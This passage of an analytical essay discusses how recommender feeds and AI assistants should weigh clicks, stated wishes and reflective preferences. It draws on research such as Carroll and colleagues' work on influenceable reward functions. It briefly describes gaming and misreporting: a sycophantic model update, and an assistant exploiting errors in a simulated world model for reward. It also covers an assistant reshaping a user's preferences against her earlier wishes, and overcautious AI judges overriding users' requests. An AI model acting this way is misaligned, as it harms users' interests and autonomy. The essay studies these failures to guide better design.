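The human study is good evidence that people rate advice differently once they know the facts. But the participants were shopping for something the researchers had told them to want, and they gave the second rating in the same session. Knowing the consequences is also only part of reflection. A smoker who wishes they didn't want cigarettes usually knows that smoking is harmful, so even perfect hindsight wouldn't resolve the conflict between their wants.

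### When the simulated consequence is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do limited damage, because they don't depend on what the assistant says and the assistant has no incentive to distort them. This independence removes the reward for persuasion, but an assistant can still learn which decisions the world model overrates.

Suppose people ask whether to leave their jobs and open a restaurant. Success is worth 1 to them, failure −1 and staying put 0. If 30% of restaurants actually succeed, opening one is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. But if the world model was trained on too many success stories and predicts that 70% succeed, the simulated users who open one will average +0.4. Training would then favour advice to open a restaurant, and raters who saw the simulated outcomes would approve of it.

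A television's resolution is also much easier to simulate than how a conversation about whether to forgive a brother will turn out. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with many stages. A developer who relied on one anyway might get an assistant that gives poor advice on whether to marry, even if its advice on wedding costs is sound.

The developer could find such errors by asking a random sample of real users, some weeks later, how things turned out and comparing their answers with the simulated outcomes. Doing this for each kind of question would show where the simulation can be trusted.

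### Standards of reflection in developers' documents

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January 2026, describes how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave. It says that relying on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse that reliance on reflection, and that people should return because Claude adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. By this standard, it is fine for Claude to write a whole website for a baker who doesn't want to learn programming, but it may not be fine to do the same for a student who is trying to learn.

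In August 2025, a few months after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. As with feeds, people may also return out of habit or attachment.

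OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, announced a new version of the company's guidelines for its models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from it about users who might regret sending an angry email. The passage says the assistant can raise that possibility and help the user think, but should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as one the user has made. OpenAI says a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse".

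In another of OpenAI's examples, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* explains that ChatGPT should check with the user, then place the order if they confirm they want an exception. If the order is for cupcakes for their child's class, ChatGPT shouldn't ask.

The earlier, considered instruction therefore delays an impulsive order but can't prevent it. thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. The time limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment usually let phone users do so.

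### Turning a document into training data

To train on a document, developers have to turn it into judgments of particular answers. One method is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. According to Liang and colleagues, a language model gives feedback on answers and refines them, which produces the data for a reward model. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it would with human ratings, except that an AI rates the answers by applying written principles.

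Suppose an AI judge applies the principle that students should rely on an assistant only in ways they would endorse on reflection. A student asks for an essay, and the judge compares a finished essay with an outline and some questions to get the student started. It picks the outline because it predicts, without anyone asking the student, that the student would later be glad to have done the writing.

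This can make the reward model much too confident. Suppose 70% of students who make this request would prefer the outline on reflection. If the students supplied the labels, the reward model would learn to score the outline about 0.85 points above the essay, which is ln(0.7/0.3). An AI judge that always picks the most likely preference would choose the outline in every case. Training would then keep widening the gap, since the formula never quite reaches a probability of 100%. The assistant might give only an outline even to a student who explains that they have already written three drafts and just want an example for comparison.

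Grading the finished assistant with the same AI judge wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the assistant has learned to match that judge's estimate of what students want. The developer has to ask students, for example by showing a random sample of them their own conversations a month later and asking whether they would want the assistant to handle the request the same way again. Liang and colleagues ran a similar test for shopping, but within a single session. The month-long study of relationship-seeking assistants followed people for long enough, but it mainly measured how much they liked and wanted the assistant.

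### The developer's idea of a good life

When a developer doesn't know what its users would want on reflection, it is likely to rely on its own views. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI says that ChatGPT should respond to a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" by asking questions and helping the user weigh the pros and cons, rather than by giving an answer. Many people would endorse that on reflection. But someone who has been weighing the pros and cons for a year may want a blunt opinion and find more questions evasive.

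The same post offers a test of whether ChatGPT is doing well: "if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured?" This test relies on an onlooker's judgment. A father might be reassured by a cautious reply that his adult daughter finds patronizing. The young adults who designed news feeds for imaginary users were also judging on behalf of someone else.

A developer could look for this bias by asking users and its own staff to judge the same conversations. If staff consistently prefer more caution than users do, even after users have had time to think, the document probably reflects the staff's values more than the users'. The developer could then no longer justify the caution as what users would want, though the staff might still be right.

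OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a check on part of this problem. The company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. The survey could show whether people approved of the rules in general, but not whether the assistant had correctly predicted what a particular user would endorse.

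Other parts of training may override even a well-written standard. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published guidelines and found that the models did not always follow them. It gives the GPT-4o update as an example, because OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the update was released. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's answers may not always live up to its constitution. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said in October 2026 that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it was exploring new training methods.

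### Asking people which value is wiser

Developers can help some people reflect and then record their conclusions, instead of predicting what people would think after reflection. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose doing this with a "moral graph". They worry that AI systems built only to follow their operators' wishes would even make addictive products if asked.

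The process begins with an interview about how an assistant should respond in a particular situation. From what the person says, it produces a values card, a short statement of something that matters to them in that situation. People then compare cards and judge whether one value is wiser than another. Each judgment becomes an arrow in the graph, recorded as three items:

(context, values card 1, values card 2)

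The second card is wiser in that context, but a value that is wise when somebody is grieving may be useless when they are choosing a mortgage.

An invented example shows how this differs from counting votes. Suppose 100 people consider how an assistant should advise someone who is thinking of leaving a secure job. Their interviews produce three cards:

| Values card | People whose interview produced it |
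|---|---|
| Protect the person's financial security | 60 |
| Encourage the person to try something new | 30 |
| Help the person talk to those who depend on their income | 10 |

If the developer counted only the values people came in with, financial security would rank first by a wide margin. But suppose that when people see the cards side by side, 65% judge the third wiser than the first, and 70% judge it wiser than the second. Both arrows point to the third card, so an assistant guided by the graph would encourage the person to talk to their family. Many people who began with financial security have changed their minds after seeing an alternative, which they could not do in an ordinary survey.

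Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants overwhelmingly endorsed the cards and said the process gave them a clearer idea of what was important to them.

This result is encouraging, but the interview, like the reflection prompts in Compass, may have given people values they didn't hold before. Researchers could test this by having a different interviewer repeat the interviews with the same people. If the new cards were very different, the first interviewer probably supplied much of the content of the original ones.

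The word "wiser" may also encourage people to choose what sounds admirable. Someone might judge patience wiser than frankness and still want a frank answer about their own business plan. To test for this, a developer could give the same people two answers to a real question of theirs, one based on each value, and later ask them which had served them better.

A developer still has to use the graph to shape the assistant's behaviour. An AI judge could find the context that best fits a user's message, look up the wisest card for that context and choose the answer that follows the card more closely. But this brings back some of the guesswork, because the judge has to decide which context applies and what the value requires there. This method also applies the participants' reflection to a user who may never have taken part.

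It therefore matters a great deal who takes part. Suppose a developer invites 1,000 people to a long interview about their values and 100 accept. People who enjoy talking through moral questions, and who may favour an assistant that explores a user's feelings before giving advice, are more likely to accept than people who would rather have a direct answer. The graph would then lean towards exploratory answers, even if the 100 participants matched the wider population in age, sex and region.

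As with surveys, the developer could pay some reluctant people to take part and give their judgments more weight. It could also ask a larger group to compare just one or two pairs of existing cards, which takes far less patience than an interview.

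## Choosing which preference to follow when they conflict

Alice, the imagined YouTube viewer, watches mostly game clips, rates games and science equally, and says after some thought that she would rather see science. All three signals may be accurate, so deciding which one the feed should follow requires an argument about which of her preferences should count, rather than better measurement.

### When choices are poor evidence

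Economists usually follow the preferences that people's choices reveal. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), Beshears, Choi and colleagues accept this for a child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but not for a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average rate such shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice partly reflects a mistake. The researchers list five conditions under which choices are likely to depart from people's actual interests, and a recommender feed can meet all five.

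**Passive choice.** At four companies, 25–43% of new employees were in the savings plan after six months when they had to sign up, compared with 86–96% when enrolment was automatic. Autoplay is also a default, so someone who watches a video because it started by itself has revealed less about their preferences than someone who searched for it.

**Complexity.** Participation in a savings plan falls by 1.5 to 2 percentage points for every ten funds added. A feed avoids overwhelming people with too many options by showing one video at a time, but then they can't compare that video with the hundreds of other candidates it didn't show. If someone watches the video, that shows only that it seemed better to them than scrolling on.

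**Limited personal experience.** New credit card holders pay five times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes them a third less likely to pay the same fee the next month. They learn because the charge appears on a bill, but people who waste an evening or believe a false story get no such notice.

**Third-party marketing.** Fees for funds that track the same share index differ by a factor of ten, partly because of how companies market the funds. On a feed, a video's thumbnail and headline are its marketing.

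**Choices between now and later.** Beshears and colleagues give an example that fits the language lesson from the earlier table of four videos. Suppose a lesson costs 4 units of effort tonight and brings 6 units of benefit tomorrow, and the viewer gives everything after the present moment half weight. Her valuation depends on when she decides:

planning days ahead: −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1

deciding tonight: −4 + ½ × 6 = −1

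She chooses the lesson if she can commit in advance, but skips it if she decides on the night. Both are choices, so a rule to "follow behaviour" doesn't determine which one to follow.

These conditions are reasons to doubt a choice, but they don't show that the person's stated preference is more accurate. Limited experience also makes survey answers less reliable, since someone who has never tried a language lesson can't easily say whether they would be glad they took one.

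Beshears and colleagues also suggest ways to get better evidence from behaviour, such as removing the default. Companies that made employees choose by a deadline had enrolment rates between those under the two defaults, but closer to the rate under automatic enrolment. A platform could likewise make new users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, with neither preselected.

Their other suggestions suit feeds less well. They would give extra weight to the choices of experienced people, which makes sense for credit card fees, but months on a feed can build habits as well as knowledge. They would also look at average behaviour, because individual errors may cancel out. But errors cancel only when they go in different directions, and a cliffhanger keeps nearly everyone watching for longer.

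### Wants that people endorse

The case for reflective preferences doesn't depend on whether they predict enjoyment better than other preferences do. Frankfurt held that people who act on a desire they reject are estranged from themselves, and that people partly make themselves who they are by deciding which desires to identify with. On this view, Alice's wish to watch fewer game clips has authority because it is her own judgment of her other desires.

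Brown quotes the philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar, who apply this idea to feeds. A person may be susceptible to headlines about how a 1990s celebrity looks now but prefer not to be, because they care about accurate information and limiting their screen time. Click logs can't record that preference, and they can't be used to separate guilty pleasures from those the person endorses.

A preference doesn't deserve priority just because it is about another preference. Someone brought up to think novels frivolous may wish she didn't enjoy them, and that wish may be less her own than the enjoyment is. Asking whether she endorses the wish doesn't solve the problem, because the same doubt applies to her endorsement.

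People also don't always know what they would endorse. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. A feed that followed only her stated wishes might never have shown her such series.

A feed can also mislead people about themselves. In another of Brown's examples, Farah thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim, but her feed shows her many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because of her neighbourhood. Not knowing this, she concludes that she must behave like a conservative and cuts back contact with her relatives. Brown therefore argues that recommenders should explain what "people like you" means.

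House's case suggests that behaviour is useful for finding content a person might want, including content they would never have thought to ask for. Once they have seen some of it, their considered judgment is the better guide to whether the feed should keep showing them that kind of content.

### Is there a true preference to find?

Some economists doubt that people who choose inconsistently have consistent underlying preferences that a platform could discover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize the common practice of treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and then reconstructing what people would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this practice implicitly assumes a rational agent trapped inside each person's psychology.

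The criticism applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model, which treats System 2's preferences as the user's own. Perhaps Alice wants science at lunchtime and games when she is tired, and there is no further fact about which she really wants. If so, a company that claimed to have found her true preference would only have favoured one of the two.

Beck (2023) replies in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that the idea of correcting preferences does not require an inner agent. An "Econ" is the perfectly rational person of economic theory. Beck relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. If Alice believes that game clips leave her miserable, wants not to be miserable and still plans an evening of them, her attitudes conflict. Anyone can point this out without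 assuming that she has a wiser self inside her.

The reply answers the objection about bad psychology, but coherence alone rarely determines what the system should show. Alice could make her attitudes consistent by giving up the clips, or by deciding that she doesn't mind feeling miserable for an hour. Until she chooses, there may be no right answer for the engineers to estimate.

The dispute matters most for systems that infer wishes people haven't expressed, such as an AI judge that predicts what a student would want on reflection. It matters less when people decide for themselves under good conditions. If Alice sets tomorrow's feed to science, the feed can follow her decision whether or not it matches some deeper preference.

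### Cheap talk and paternalism

Economists have traditionally distrusted what people say they want because, unlike making a choice, telling a survey that you want more science has no real consequences.

Beshears and colleagues agree that nobody should take people's reports of their own preferences at face value, but they don't think economists should ignore them either. People sometimes say things to impress others, but they also buy and do things for the same reason. Reports can help predict later behaviour, and a good theory should explain both. In the American data they cite, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying to. A theory based only on cigarette sales would leave out both the wish to quit and the attempts.

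The objection is also weaker for feeds than for most markets. A click is free and takes very little time, so it is hardly more of a commitment than a survey answer. A platform can also give people a reason to answer carefully by acting on what they say, for example by removing half of tomorrow's game clips if they choose "more science". Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment even gave up money to have time limits.

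Paternalism is a more serious worry. A company that overrides what people do, on the grounds that they would want something else after reflection, gives itself a great deal of power. It may also err in its own favor, for example by deciding that reflective users would want to spend more time with its product.

Ranking by clicks still involves choosing for the user, since every ranking puts something first and engineers chose to count clicks. But following a person's instruction is different from acting on a guess about what is good for them. Showing Alice fewer game clips is paternalistic if the company does it unasked for her own good, but not if she requested it, even if she would have clicked on the clips. The more a decision relies on the company's guess, the easier it should be for the user to see and reverse.

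### When the system has changed the person

A system can change what people want as well as infer it. When it does, every signal it uses may partly reflect its own earlier outputs.

Lerman describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people evaluated songs by unknown artists. The songs were ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them, so songs that got an early lead moved up the list and attracted more downloads. The researchers ran identical versions side by side, and a song's popularity varied widely between them. If downloads had only revealed existing tastes, the same songs should have done well in every version.

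MusicLab shows that a ranking can change what people choose, but not that it has a lasting effect on them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider the harder case, in which what the person wants changes. In one of their examples, a woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. The assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging healthy meals. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

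Training normally adds up rewards from one fixed function. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers whatever affects their judgments, including beliefs and moods:

total = Σ R_θ(what the system does at each step)

The difficulty is that someone has to choose which θ does the judging.

### Bob before and after

Their simplest example has a man called Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob judge the system's actions differently:

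| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −100 | +100 |

Each Bob applies his scores to every step, including steps when he is in the other state. Suppose the system runs for three days and Bob starts in his natural state. If the system leaves him alone every day, natural Bob's total is 30 and conspiracy theorist Bob's is −300. If it shows him conspiracies every day, natural Bob's total is −300 and conspiracy theorist Bob's is 300.

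Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at each step | Show: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end, judging all three days | Show: 300, compared with 30 |
| Initial | Bob as he was at the start | Leave alone: 30, compared with −300 |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have become without the system | Leave alone |
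| Constrained real-time | Bob at each step, but the system must not change how he develops | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Bob now, looking only one step ahead | Leave alone: 10, compared with −100 |
| Privileged | Whichever Bob the developer thinks is right | Depends on the developer |
| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | Both Bobs, each of whom must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Leave alone |

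The real-time and final objectives reward turning Bob into someone who is easy to please, and both resemble common practice. Carroll and colleagues match the real-time objective to recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time, and the final objective to the usual way of training assistants, in which people compare answers after reading them.

Ratings given in hindsight also rely on the user's later judgment. That is fairly safe when an assistant recommends a television, because it can't change whether the screen has 8K resolution, but much less safe for a political feed, which can change what the viewer later thinks of it.

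Planning further ahead can make matters worse. Under the real-time objective, leaving Bob alone scores 20 over two days and showing him conspiracies scores 0, but showing him conspiracies has the higher total from the third day. Even if natural Bob scored the first day at −1,000, showing them would have the higher total from the thirteenth day, because the converted Bob adds 100 a day instead of 10. But a system that looks only one step ahead isn't safe either, because it prefers clickbait, which scores well immediately and loses the user's trust later.

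### Why no formula settles it

Most of the objectives in the table protect Bob, but Carroll and colleagues show why a developer can't simply pick one of those. They use the same numbers in a different example. Diana is tired and doomscrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want (−100), or leave her alone (+10). Once she has exercised, she has more energy and wants the nudges (+100), even for times when she is tired.

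The numbers are the same in both cases, so the objectives that protect Bob from conspiracy theories also leave Diana inactive. Many people would want the system to treat the two differently, though it is debatable whether Diana's trainer should respect her wish to be left alone. No formula that uses only these numbers can distinguish the cases, so somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

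Following the original self also has problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, a system that follows those preferences keeps him one, and pulls him back if he starts to change his mind. Such a system can even change people in ways they later wish it hadn't. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet. The assistant encourages him because that is what he wanted at the start, and he becomes a poet but hates the life.

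The last objective in the table is the most cautious, since it permits influence only if no version of the person would rather the system had done nothing. It would allow teaching that the student welcomes both before and after. But in many cases, including Diana's, it permits no influence at all. It also requires a definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to give for a feed because even a chronological feed influences its readers.

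The examples are deliberately small, and they assume that the system knows exactly how each version of a person would score everything. The real-time objective also adds together the scores of the two versions of Bob as if both used the same scale, an assumption that philosophers and economists dispute. Even so, better measurement won't be enough to fix these objectives if none of them works well when the scores are known.

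### Shaped answers and how to detect them

Survey answers and reflective judgments are as open to influence as clicks. Someone who has watched conspiracy videos for a year may spend an afternoon thinking about his feed and sincerely conclude that he wants more of these videos, because most of what he knows about their subjects came from the feed. More time to think won't help much if all his information has the same source.

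Asking him again next year may not help either. Carroll and colleagues point out that if the system has locked in a person's preferences, that person may just repeat them. A platform needs answers that the system has had less chance to shape, and can get them in three ways.

A developer can survey people before they get a new feature and keep the answers. It can also withhold the feature from a random holdout group and ask them the same question later. It can also give some users a break from the feature, then ask them again.

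An invented example shows how these work together. Before a new ranking starts, 30% of users say they want more political argument in their feeds. Six months later, 45% of users with the new ranking say so, compared with 33% of the holdout group. The new ranking therefore accounts for about 12 points of the 15-point rise, and something else, perhaps an election, accounts for the other 3. The platform then returns a random set of users to the old ranking for two months, and the share of them who want more political argument falls to 36%. So about 9 of the 12 points lasted only while people were using the new ranking.

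That pattern suggests an appetite sustained by the ranking rather than a settled interest. But how long a change lasts doesn't prove that it was good or bad. People who stop playing the piano may also lose interest in it. The platform should also show people their earlier answers and ask whether they are glad they changed. One person might say, "I used to find politics boring, and I'm glad I don't now," while another might miss having calmer evenings.

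Each comparison has a weakness. People surveyed in advance may not know what they are missing. Members of the holdout group still read posts written for the new ranking. Early in a break, answers may reflect boredom or old habits, so the platform should ask more than once during the break. It should also choose at random who takes a break, because people who volunteer probably already want to change.

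When a user's earlier and later answers still disagree, a reasonable policy is to stop promoting the disputed content. For example, a feed can let people look for political arguments without showing them more because of their new interest. This limits how much a company can gain by changing people, and lets them choose what to do next without the company deciding which of their preferences is right.

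### What people want for everyone

Some preferences never appear in any one person's signals, however carefully the platform collects them. For example, a student may use an app because all her friends do, but wish that none of them used it.

In this invented example, a world without the app is worth 0 to each student:

| | Value to her |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | 0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −2 |
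| Everyone uses it except her | −6 |

Using the app makes her 4 points better off, given that her friends are there. She will open it every day, and she might truthfully call it worth her time. Even after careful reflection on her own use, she should stay. Yet she and every other student would be 2 points better off if the app didn't exist.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of conflict among students who used TikTok and Instagram, many of whom would rather the platform they used did not exist.

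An ordinary A/B test can't detect the problem. If the platform removes the app from one student at random, she drops from −2 to −6, which appears to show how much she valued it. To detect the problem, researchers would have to remove the app from whole schools or groups of friends and compare them with others that kept it. They could also ask students how much they would need to be paid to quit the app alone, and how much to quit together with everyone they know. If the second amount is much lower, or students would even pay to quit together, much of the app's apparent value comes from not being left out.

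The same reasoning applies to single features. People may post edited photos because others do, or reply within minutes because the app shows when they have read a message. A platform could switch such a feature off for everyone in a school, then ask the students whether they want it back. An individual setting wouldn't solve the problem, because a student who turned off photo editing while others kept using it would look worse by comparison.

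Knowing what each person wants for everyone doesn't settle what to do. If 60% of people at a school would rather an app didn't exist and 40% love it, somebody has to decide how much the minority's loss counts. If the company closed the app, everyone might also move to a rival. A ranking formula can't resolve these problems, so schools, legislatures or users acting together have to.

### A guide to common conflicts

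The table below applies these arguments to conflicts that designers of feeds and assistants are likely to face. Its recommendations are starting points, and the last column describes how to tell when each one is wrong.

| Conflict | Signal to favour | Reason | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| People click on an item but rate it badly | The rating | They clicked before they knew what it contained | Survey people who skipped the item or left early as well |
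| People watch for longer than they say they want to | Limits or choices they set in advance | They decide without the next video in front of them | Offer limits to a random half of users and compare viewing |
| Someone asks for less of a topic, then watches it | The request, until they change it | The request was deliberate, and the viewing may be the habit they want help with | Ask from time to time whether the request still stands |
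| Someone names an interest but never opens anything on it | Neither, yet | They may only admire the interest, or the items may be poor | Show a few good items, then ask whether to keep the topic |
| Behaviour points to an interest the person has never mentioned | Behaviour for a small trial, then their judgment | People can't ask for what they haven't discovered | Explain why the items appeared and ask whether they want more |
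| Users like an answer that turns out to be wrong | Evidence of accuracy, and ratings given after the outcome | Users can't mark down a mistake they haven't noticed | Check a random sample of highly rated answers |
| The developer predicts that a user will regret a harmless request | The request, after one question at most | The prediction is a guess, and the user is there to ask | Ask users later whether the question was welcome |
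| People's considered views change after months of use | Neither automatically; stop reinforcing the change | The system may have produced the later view | Compare with earlier answers, a holdout group and users on a break |
| Each person wants to use a feature but wishes nobody had it | Questions about what everyone should have | Individual choices include the cost of being left out | Remove the feature from whole groups, then ask whether they want it back |
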